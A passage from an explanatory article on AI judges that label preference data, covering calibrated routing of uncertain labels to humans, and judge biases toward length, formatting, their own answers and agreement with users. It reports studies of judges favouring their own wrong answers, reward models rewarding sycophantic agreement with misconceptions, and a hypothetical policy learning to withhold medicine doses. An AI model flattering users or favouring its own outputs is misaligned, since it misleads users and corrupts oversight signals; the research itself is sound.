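The reserve of 1 covers the worst case for a single new comparison. Suppose the target is 10% and a threshold keeps 500 calibration labels, of which 49 are wrong. The 451 correct labels add 45.1 and the 49 errors subtract 44.1, which leaves exactly the reserve of 1, so the threshold just passes. One more error would make it fail. SCOPE picks the loosest threshold that passes. For the same 500 labels, the upper bound in *Trust or Escalate* would allow only about 40 errors.

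Badshah and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters as judges on three sets of human preferences. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error rate among kept labels was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Coverage, the share of labels kept, ranged from 24.6% for the smallest judge on MT-Bench to 98.3% for a 32-billion-parameter judge on RewardBench.

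SCOPE makes nearly as many errors as its target allows, as intended. A developer who sets a 10% target and keeps 8,000 labels should expect almost 800 of them to be wrong. The guarantee is also weaker than the one in *Trust or Escalate*, because it holds on average over many possible calibration sets. Since that average is so close to 10%, a developer who calibrates once can easily get an error rate slightly above 10%.

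SCOPE's proof also has a gap, because it treats a new comparison as interchangeable with the calibration comparisons even though the method chose its threshold to fit only the calibration comparisons. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, explains that the standard guarantee needs a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes, and can otherwise fail badly. Deciding when to abstain doesn't meet that condition, since loosening the threshold can add either correct labels or errors. Angelopoulos derives a replacement guarantee with an extra error term and expects the term to be small when confidence ranks errors reasonably well. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, also show that the excess error shrinks as the calibration set grows relative to the number of thresholds tried.

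SCOPE's measured error rates suggest that the gap matters little on these benchmarks. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper by the same three researchers on checking factual answers, returns to upper confidence bounds and adds a stricter version that corrects for searching many thresholds.

### A 5% average with a slice that is 60% wrong

Both methods limit the error rate over all kept labels together. In the running example, the developer keeps 8,000 labels and 400 are wrong. Suppose 300 of those errors fall in a slice of 500 comparisons.

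| | Kept labels | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Everything else | 7,500 | 100 | 1.3% |
| Total | 8,000 | 400 | 5% |

A guarantee of at most 5% errors holds here, even though the judge does worse than a coin toss in the slice. If the calibration set has 500 comparisons and the judge keeps 400 of them, about 25 will belong to the slice, with 15 errors, and the other 375 will have 5 errors. The calibration set therefore contains signs that errors are concentrated in the slice, but the method uses only the total of 20.

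To see what a reward model learns from the slice, suppose it consists of questions about medicines. One answer gives the usual dose and the other only says to ask a pharmacist. Suppose too that the relevant humans always prefer the answer with the dose. The kept labels favour the pharmacist answer 300 times and the dose 200 times. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap that best fits these labels is

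ln(300 / 200) ≈ 0.41

in favour of the pharmacist answer. The 200 correct labels make the gap smaller but don't reverse it. A policy trained to maximise the score then earns more by withholding the dose every time, so labels that were wrong 60% of the time can produce a policy that is wrong on nearly every such question.

This assumes that the reward model learns the slice from the slice's own labels. If it can't tell medicine questions from others, and the other 7,500 labels mostly reward direct answers, it may correctly prefer direct answers on medicine questions too. Human labels on the comparisons that the judge routes to people also help. If the judge routed a fifth of its medicine questions, the same share as overall, people would label another 125, and correct labels would outnumber wrong ones 325 to 300. But a bias strong enough to make the judge confident and wrong on most of a slice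 will probably also make it route fewer comparisons there.

The same thing happens outside AI training. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) tested a system that silences false alarms in intensive care, with its error rate limited to 5%. The overall rate stayed within the limit every time, but the rate pooled over three runs was 2.9% for alarms with complete signals and 7.5% (16 of 213) for alarms without a usable pulse signal.

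### New comparisons must resemble the calibration data

The guarantees assume that the calibration comparisons and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that they could be shuffled together without changing the probabilities. A calibration sample drawn at random from the same batch as the new comparisons satisfies this, but one drawn from last year's prompts or a different model's answers may not.

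A change in the mix of comparisons can break the guarantee by itself. If the slice in the example doubled to 1,000 of the 8,000 kept labels and the error rates within each group stayed the same, there would be about 693 errors, or 8.7%, which is above the 5% limit.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured this effect on models that answer multiple-choice science questions and abstain when unsure. They set a single threshold to limit errors to 10%, using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, versus 11% when the mix stayed the same. The researchers had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which exaggerates the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead,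 the 47% fell to 31%.

Changing the prompt can do more damage. When Salem and colleagues asked the model to reason before answering but kept the old threshold, its error rate was 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions, compared with 67% before. A developer who rewrites the judge's instructions should expect to recalibrate.

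The guarantee can still hold after some changes. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another. It still met its target in more than 90% of runs, with somewhat lower coverage. But both sets of answers came from the same collection of user conversations, so the prompts were similar. Training the policy is a harder case, because it shifts the answers toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

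### The calibration labels must come from the right people

The methods guarantee agreement with whoever labelled the calibration set. Jung and colleagues used the majority choice of several annotators as the human label for the summaries, and a single person's choice for chatbot conversations. If the developer cares about the judgment of pharmacists but hires general annotators, the guarantee doesn't cover agreement with pharmacists.

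The danger is greatest when the annotators share the judge's bias. Suppose they would make the same mistake as the judge on 250 of the 400 confident errors. From the calibration set, the developer would then estimate about 150 errors in 8,000 labels, or 1.9%, and might lower the threshold and keep even more labels.

Random mistakes in the human labels make the method answer fewer questions than it safely could, whereas a bias that annotators share with the judge hides errors. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of their calibration labels at random, the share of questions the model answered fell from 85% to 9%, with almost no errors among those answers. The method became too strict because most of the flips turned correct answers into apparent errors.

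Majority labels can also hide errors. If a minority of users reasonably wants a different kind of answer, a judge that always matches the majority label has no errors by this measure. Whether that is acceptable depends on whom the policy is meant to serve. The developer has to decide that before collecting labels.

### What a guarantee for each slice would need

A developer can also ask for an error limit in every slice and set a separate threshold for each. This takes many more human labels, because each slice needs enough of its own. The table gives the fewest kept labels that people must check in each slice to guarantee a limit with 95% confidence, assuming they find no errors. The last column splits the 5% chance of failure equally among 20 slices, so that all 20 guarantees hold at once with 95% confidence.

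| Error limit | One slice | Each of 20 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 57 |
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |

Real slices contain some errors, which raises the number of human checks needed. If people find errors in 2% of the labels they check, guaranteeing a 5% limit in each of 20 slices takes about 400 checks per slice, or 8,000 in total. In the running example, people would have to check every kept label, so routing would save no checking. The number of checks depends on the number of slices, not the size of the dataset, so the requirement would be manageable for a developer with a million comparisons. Finding a bad slice also takes far fewer checks than proving that a slice is good. In the slice that is 60% wrong, ten human labels would typically reveal six errors.

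Separate thresholds also lower coverage. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for each level of difficulty as well as one for all questions, and corrected for the number of groups. This eliminated violations for their two better models, but the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48% for one and from 70% to 48% for the other. The difficulty groups were based on the model's own confidence, so they wouldn't isolate a bias, because a biased judge's confident errors would be grouped with the easy questions.

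The developer therefore has to know which features to group by. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tries to reduce this need. Its method describes each comparison by the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, then uses human labels to find and correct groups where the confidence is too high or too low. It can adjust two comparisons with the same confidence differently, which ordinary recalibration can't do. Without length as an explicit input, the method reduced the judge's worst calibration error across length groups by about 60% on the median dataset. Adding an input for which answer was longer removed 32% of the remaining error on average.

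A developer could then route on the corrected confidence, so more of the biased verdicts reach people. The correction doesn't cap the error rate among the kept labels in each slice, and it is less reliable for rare groups, which have few human labels to learn from. It can also miss a bias entirely if the numerical summary doesn't capture the feature behind that bias.

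## Preference for longer answers and for the judge's own answers

To correct a biased judge, a developer needs to know which feature of the answers causes the bias. Two obvious candidates are length and whether the judge's own model wrote the answer. Neither preference is always a mistake, because longer answers are often more complete and a strong model's answers are often better. Researchers therefore try to separate the part of each preference that reflects quality from the part that doesn't. Recent results on length conflict, with some judges favouring padding and others penalising it. Strong judges mostly pick their own answers because those answers are better, but they can also pick them when they are wrong. Many of the affected verdicts stay the same when the order of the answers is swapped. Researchers still mostly have to infer whether the judge is also highly confident in them.

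### The early finding and its correction

Length bias was one of the early problems researchers found in AI judges. Norman and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which length and style accounted for 20–40% of the variation in verdicts. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled score for AlpacaEval, which ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a reference model.

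Length control estimates how often the judge would pick a chatbot's answers if both answers were equally long. In simplified form, it fits this formula to the judge's verdicts on many pairs:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = q + c × (extra length of A)

P is the chance that the judge picks A, c is the effect of length, and q is A's advantage when the lengths are equal. Suppose c is 0.2 per 100 words, and a chatbot whose answers run 200 words longer than the reference answers wins 65% of the time. A 65% win rate corresponds to log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), of 0.62. The extra length accounts for 0.4 of that, and the remaining 0.22 corresponds to a win rate of 55% at equal length.

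A developer could correct individual labels in the same way. Suppose a judge has a stronger length effect, 0.5 points per 100 words, and prefers an answer that is 400 words longer. The score gap is 3 points, which gives a confidence of 0.95. Subtracting the 2 points due to length leaves a gap of 1 and a confidence of 0.73, so the comparison goes to a human.

But c also includes the legitimate value of length. If longer answers in the data are more complete, a perfect judge would also have a positive c, and removing it would make that judge worse. Human labels on the same pairs can help, because the bias is only the difference between the judge's c and the humans' c. This comparison fails if the annotators are also biased toward length.

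### Padding an answer without adding content

A more direct test varies the length and keeps the content fixed. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used 50 questions on subjects from mathematics to creative writing. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and an expanded version meant to elaborate without adding facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The score is the share of pairs where the judge picks the longer answer minus the share where it picks the shorter, so it runs from −1 to +1.

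The table shows Soumik's scores with a simple prompt and with a combined method. The combined method prompts the judge for reasoning and rubric scores, runs each pair in both orders, and records a tie if the two verdicts disagree. The last column gives the correlation between each judge's verdicts and differences in answer length, which Norman and colleagues measured on MT-Bench.

| Judge | Padding score, simple prompt | Padding score, combined method | Correlation with length |
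|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 0.004 |

With the simple prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favour the longer answer, GPT-4o is neutral and Claude leans towards the shorter one. With only 50 pairs, one standard error is about 0.14 if the judge never calls a tie, so Claude's −0.12 could easily be chance. In 16 of the pairs, the answer that was meant to be expanded was actually shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, so the longer answer in them was the original.

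As a control, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. So they can detect when extra length is useful, and a correction that removed every preference for length would also remove this ability.

The combined method made the length preference stronger in four of the five judges, and turned Claude's mild preference for short answers into a mild preference for long ones. But it also raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. A developer who checked only overall agreement would have adopted the method without noticing that it made this bias worse.

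Formatting had a larger effect than length for every judge except Llama. Soumik wrote the same content once as plain prose and once with headings, lists and bold type, and showed each pair in both orders. On the same scale from −1 to +1, four judges favoured the formatted version by 0.40 to 0.76, and GPT-4o by 0.10. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73–97% of the time. The human figure is rough, because one of the annotators was Soumik and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Long answers often have headings and lists, so a study of ordinary answers can confuse a preference for formatting with a preference for length.

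### How a near-zero correlation fits with a preference for padding

All 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' study had a correlation with length below 0.011. Taken literally, this means length explains at most about 0.01% of the variation in verdicts. Both studies included the five judges in the table, so the choice of models can't explain the conflict.

Part of the answer is that the two tests use different pairs. Suppose a judge has a small push of 0.5 toward the longer answer. When two answers are equally good, nothing opposes the push, so the judge always picks the longer one and scores +1 on the padding test. On ordinary pairs, the quality gap is usually larger than 0.5, so the push changes few verdicts and hardly affects the correlation. The padding test can therefore detect the direction of even a small bias, but it is a poor measure of the bias's size. A push of 0.5 alone gives a confidence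 of only 0.62, so a threshold of 0.9 would send all of those padded pairs to people.

A correlation can also hide effects that cancel. If a judge rewards completeness on some pairs and penalizes rambling on others, the overall correlation between length and preference may be close to zero even though length matters in both cases.

Even so, the correlations are surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, a judge that ignores length should still typically show a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction by chance. A judge that rewards completeness, as all five of Soumik's judges did, would normally show a clear positive correlation when fuller answers tend to be better. The way Norman and colleagues computed the measure may have pushed the values toward zero, so these values are weak evidence that length bias has disappeared.

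Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from their results. They used a single prompt template and one measure of length bias, and they turned off the built-in reasoning of newer models. Soumik's results support the warning, since asking GPT-4o to reason before its verdict moved its padding score from −0.04 to +0.26.

### Reward models that penalise length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether length can override correctness in five reward models, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, they took a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length (about 170 and 180 words on average). They then had a language model expand the correct solution to about 480 words. A reward model that ignores padding should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often in its short and long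 versions.

The "corrected" column shows the result for the long version after a change inside the reward model, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct answer | Accuracy, long correct answer | Long answer, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
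| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The older DeBERTa model shows the familiar bias toward longer answers. It can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they are equally long, but it picks the correct one 84% of the time when that one is also longer. The four newer models are all less accurate when the correct solution is long. Their developers trained them on data chosen to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. The rewrites may also be worse, since padding can make a solution harder to follow or introduce mistakes, but they were still meant to be correct, and the models were comparing them with wrong answers.

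Whether a judge favours longer or shorter answers can also depend on the test. Skywork Llama 8B lost 7.5 points of accuracy on the long solutions. But on RewardBench 2, a general set of labelled answers, the same model tended to score longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.27. Some of that correlation may exist because the longer answers were better.

To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues worked with the list of numbers, h, that a reward model computes just before it produces a score. They averaged h over long correct solutions and over short ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. Scaled to length 1, call it p. The correction removes the part of h that lies along p:

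h′ = h − (pᵀh) p

The model then scores h′ in place of h, which requires no retraining. This change removed most of the accuracy gap in three of the four newer models. In DeBERTa, it removed the false advantage but left the model no better than chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to new GSM8K problems, the average accuracy of the picks rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

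This has an advantage over the regression formula, which uses one value of c for every prompt. Fein and colleagues point out that a correction that removes a correlation across all prompts may still leave one among the answers to a single prompt. The regression also has to assume how scores depend on length, for instance that each extra word adds the same amount.

The study's corrections, which also target other biases, generally narrowed the average score gap between better and worse answers. If the routing threshold stays the same, a narrower gap lowers confidence and sends more comparisons to people, so a developer should recalibrate the threshold after applying such corrections.

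| Test | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length on ordinary pairs | A push that moves many verdicts the same way | A push that matters only on close pairs, and opposite effects that cancel |
| Padding one of two equal answers | The direction of even a small push | The size of the push |
| Right answer against wrong, at two lengths | Length overriding correctness | Length deciding matters of taste |

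The third test is the most informative for routing because it produces verdicts that people would clearly reverse. But it needs tasks with checkable answers, and much of what chatbots write can't be checked that way.

### When a judge is right to prefer itself

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to pick answers that its own model wrote. It matters when the training data mixes answers from several models, as many public datasets do. One dataset that Fein and colleagues used contains answers from 24 models. If the judge's own model wrote both answers, self-preference does not favour either one.

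A high rate of picking its own answers doesn't prove that a judge is biased, since those answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated bias from justified preference by using tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions and a set of programming exercises. Eleven judges, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a tiny Llama model to GPT-4o. The judges weren't told which model had written each answer, and they saw each pair in both orders. An answer counted as the winner only if it won in both orders, or won in one and tied in the other.

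They then looked at pairs where exactly one answer was right. Self-preference is deserved when the judge's own answer is right, and harmful when the judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one. The figures for the largest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, are averages over the seven opponents.

| | Mathematics | Knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs: picks its own answer | 55% | 53% | 31% |
| Exactly one right, picks its own: its own is right | 97% | 84% | 85% |
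| Only the opponent is right: still picks its own | 86% | 73% | 63% |

The last two rows are consistent because their percentages have different denominators. Suppose the judge's own answer is right in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and the judge picks it in 930 of those. In the other 50 pairs its answer is wrong, but it still picks that answer in 43, or 86%. Then 930 of its 973 votes for itself are correct, which is about 96%. The judge is right on nearly 94% of all the pairs, but on only 14% of the 50 where its own answer is wrong.

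The 86% comes from few cases, because a 72-billion-parameter model rarely fails a mathematics problem that a much weaker model solves. The rate was 100% against five of the seven opponents. Against GPT-4o, which was more often right when Qwen was wrong, it was 53% in mathematics and 21% on knowledge questions. The average gives each opponent equal weight, so it makes the problem look more severe than it was against GPT-4o, the strongest opponent.

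Models that were better at solving the tasks were generally better at judging them, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on knowledge and 0.90 in code. But stronger models tended to choose their own answers more often when those answers were wrong. Within the Qwen family, this rate in mathematics rose from 57% at 7 billion parameters to 71% at 32 billion and 86% at 72 billion. There are exceptions, such as Llama 3.3 70B, whose rate in mathematics was 34%. Where the pattern holds, a developer who upgrades the judge gets fewer errors, but the judge is more likely to favor its own answer in the errors that remain.

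### Self-preference on open-ended answers

Most comparisons have no answer key, so other studies use AI judges to estimate quality. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), a separate group, start from the same model of bias as the formula d = q + b. They measure how often a judge picks its own answers and subtract how often a panel of three other language models picks those answers. On 100 pairs, the panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

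By this measure, large models have little self-preference. When judging its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) picked its own 41.7 percentage points more often than the panel did. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 2.1 points. This is consistent with the findings on mathematics because the measure averages over all pairs, including the many where a strong model is right to prefer its own answer, whereas the 86% covers only pairs where the judge's answer was wrong.

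The smallest model's score may also reflect poor judging. Its answers should rarely beat those of a 70-billion-parameter model, so if it picked winners at random, it would give itself half the wins, far more than its answers merited, and would look strongly biased.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference in 20 newer models on answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer to 100 prompts from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25. Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones in both orders. The bias score is

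share of pairs where it picks its own answer in both orders − the same share for other models' answers

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score. It picked its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, which gives +0.307. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored +0.226. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −0.229, so it tended to vote against its own answers. Eight models leaned toward their own answers, nine leaned away and three were close to neutral. Being a good judge did not protect against the bias, since LongCat was also the best of the 20 at spotting the better answer when the quality gap was large.

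The equal-quality pairs are less closely matched than the 0.25 limit suggests, because the two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average. On a deliberately difficult sample, human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal about 80% of the time.

Yang and colleagues' baseline also fails to remove general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, although they intend it to. Their definition counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once from each answer's side, so the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whichever answers it prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and writes them would still get a positive score. Some of the measured self-preference could therefore be length bias, and some of the negative scores could belong to models that reward writing unlike their own.

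### Why a judge might prefer its own answers

One explanation is that the judge recognises its own text. As Chen and colleagues recount, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that models better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly.

A judge might also favour familiar wording without recognising who wrote it. A language model assigns a high probability to text like its own, and may mistake predictable text for good text. Fein and colleagues looked for something similar in reward models, which write no answers of their own. They measured how predictable each answer was to one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations were weak, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 in size for some pairings. Some were positive and others negative. Reward models therefore respond slightly to the styles of particular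 language models, but do not always favour them.

*Beyond the Surface* gives stronger evidence that wording matters. In its experiment, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same lively style. Llama 3.1 8B's excess of votes for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points, and the 70-billion-parameter version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. The judges could have been recognizing their own answers or favoring familiar wording, because rewriting removes the cues for both. Rewriting might also narrow real differences in quality, though the researchers checked that it changed the meaning little.

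The remaining explanation is that the judge repeats a mistake its own model made when answering, without preferring its own text. A judge that would itself answer 42 will mark 42 as correct whoever wrote it, and its own model is likely to have written 42. Chen and colleagues' mathematics results can't separate this from the other explanations, because the judge's wrong answer always contains both its wording and its mistake. Showing the judge the same wrong solution in another model's words would separate them. If the judge still picked it, wording could not be the main cause, and hiding the author or rewriting the answers would help little. The problem would also affect comparisons where the judge's own model wrote both answers, since the judge could pick whichever one repeats its mistake.

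### Reasoning before the verdict

If the judge is repeating a mistake, working through the problem might expose it. Chen and colleagues compared judges that gave only a verdict with the same models when they wrote a short chain of reasoning first, and with reasoning models built on the same base models. The table shows how often two of the judges picked their own wrong answer over a right one.

| Judge and task | Verdict only | Short reasoning | Reasoning model |
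|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 71% | 56% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, knowledge | 76% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, code | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 34% | 21% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge | 73% | 69% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, code | 44% | 35% | 9% |

Reasoning helps most in code and mathematics, where a judge can check each step. It helps less with knowledge questions, presumably because thinking longer doesn't supply a missing fact. The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of reasoning, because the reasoning models judged their own new answers, which contained different mistakes. The researchers did not repeat the test with Qwen2.5-72B, the judge with the 86% rate.

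Reasoning seems to help much less on open-ended answers of equal quality, where there is often no mistake to find. Yang and colleagues found that asking for reasoning sometimes slightly raised self-preference. In *Beyond the Surface*, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B picked its own answers 4.8 percentage points more often than the panel did, compared with 2.6 points for the ordinary chat version. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it does not suggest that reasoning helped.

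Yang and colleagues had more success by breaking up the decision. Their prompt makes the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decides. This makes it harder for one general impression to determine the result. The prompt reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% among four models with a high bias, but most of that came from LongCat, whose score fell by 69.9%. The other three improved much less.

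### Whether routing would send these verdicts to people

Several of these studies tested whether verdicts held when the order of the answers was swapped. With the combined method, Llama 3.3 70B picked the longer answer in both orders on at least 56% of Soumik's pairs. LongCat picked its own answer in both orders on 74% of equal-quality pairs. The 86% for Qwen2.5-72B counts only verdicts for which the swapped order gave the same result or a tie. A developer who uses agreement between the two orders as the confidence signal would keep most of these labels.

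A verdict that stays the same when the two answers are swapped can still have low confidence on other signals. Many recent judges have so little position bias that even a score gap of 0.3 can be stable under a swap. That gap gives a confidence of only 0.57, so a threshold of 0.9 would send the comparison to a human.

None of the studies reports the confidence of the affected verdicts. Chen and colleagues had access to it, since their judges chose the most probable of three labels, but they report only the choices. When they describe stronger models as more confident in their own wrong answers, they mean that these models pick those answers more often. Norman and colleagues left calibration out because most providers don't reveal token probabilities.

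The closest evidence on length is the earlier test of JEV, whose confident verdicts were wrong about five times as often when the worse answer had the more elaborate style. Elaborate style combines length with formatting and tone, so we can only infer how many of the errors come from length alone.

The case for high confidence in harmful self-preference rests on its likely mechanism. If a judge makes the same mistake as its own model, it will treat the wrong answer as correct and the right one as an error, so the score gap should be large. With a judge like GPT-4.1 mini in the Indeed study, whose token probabilities were nearly always close to 1, a router would keep these labels whatever the mechanism. A simple, direct test would be to repeat the mathematics comparisons, record the confidence of each verdict, and count how many of the judge's votes for its own wrong answers reach 0.9.

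When two answers are about equally good, even if one is padded, few individual labels are confident errors, because people have no firm preference for the labels to contradict. But if the judge is confident enough for those labels to be kept, and most of them favour the longer answer or the judge's own style, the reward model will learn that preference from thousands of labels that each look acceptable.

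## Agreement with views stated in the prompt

A judge can also favour an answer because it agrees with something in the prompt. This may be an opinion in the user's message. Researchers call this preference sycophancy when the opinion is wrong or the answer should have challenged it. The judge's own instructions may also contain a claim about the right verdict, such as a note that a reviewer has already rejected an answer. As with length bias, swapping the order of the answers reveals neither effect.

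### What human raters rewarded in 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for sycophancy in human preference labels. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 human-labelled comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared them on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers used these features to predict which answer people chose. Other things equal, people were more likely to choose the answer that matched the user's views, and this was consistently one of the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

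The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Some of that is probably a preference for fuller answers, since the bare corrections gave no details. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

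The test was hard because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The hardest misconceptions were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, so gaps in its knowledge may explain part of the 45%.

### Preference data and judge rubrics

Newer reward models show the same tendency on a minority of prompts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) used factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each prompt, a model generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

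They also worked out when human preferences would produce such a gap. Let P be the chance that people prefer a given agreeing answer to a given correction. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits the preferences exactly will favour agreement on a prompt if

average of ln(P / (1 − P)) > 0

Lopsided pairs count heavily in this average. If people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is about −0.1, so the reward model slightly favours correction. Likewise, a few pairs on which a judge almost always picks the agreeing answer can outweigh many on which it mildly prefers the correction.

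In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreement is often the right response. They used an AI grader to measure how much each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

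| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement occurs where the user is right. The Chatbot Arena results are more worrying because its voters, who are real users, strongly favoured validation even when the user's moral claim was invalid.

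The judge's rubric can also lead it to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to have this effect, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. The one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, against a judge using each rubric. Models trained with these rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for models trained with rubrics that favoured the opposite values and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral rubric.

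That effect is modest even though the values were chosen to produce an effect, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. But a judge with a bad rubric can be confident and wrong. If the rubric rewards avoiding disagreement, the judge can be confident that an answer does so and therefore that it should win.

### How much preferences are to blame

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) disputes that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. The study tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of training. Its three benchmarks cover giving in to pushback on factual questions, echoing opinions, and flattering users who ask for advice.

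Before preference training, developers fine-tune a model on example conversations. After that stage, the sycophancy scores of the models tested were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.2 points on average.

The three models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. More importantly, larger models that had already undergone preference training generated much of the fine-tuning data, so human preferences could have shaped the data before these models were trained on it.

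Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in OLMo 3, which both studies tested. They challenged the model's correct answers to multiple-choice questions. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% after. Both studies found that preference training made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to give in to pushback.

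The two studies may disagree about OLMo 3 largely because they tested it differently. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last with citations, and the model already gave in about 60% of the time before preference training. Blank and colleagues mostly used short challenges, which leave more room for preference training to increase how often the model gives in.

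Their explanation for the increase also means that a human reviewer could agree with every label and the trained model would still become more sycophantic. In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred answer and a tiny one wrote every rejected answer. The large model gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. When the researchers trained on this half with the labels reversed, OLMo 3's rate fell to 0.6%. Yet the data contained no examples of a model giving in. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those both answers did what the user asked.

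Preference data can therefore add sycophancy, but removing sycophancy from the labels would not guarantee an unsycophantic judge. An AI judge is usually a language model that has also been through the earlier training stages, so a developer needs to test the judge directly.

### From answering to judging

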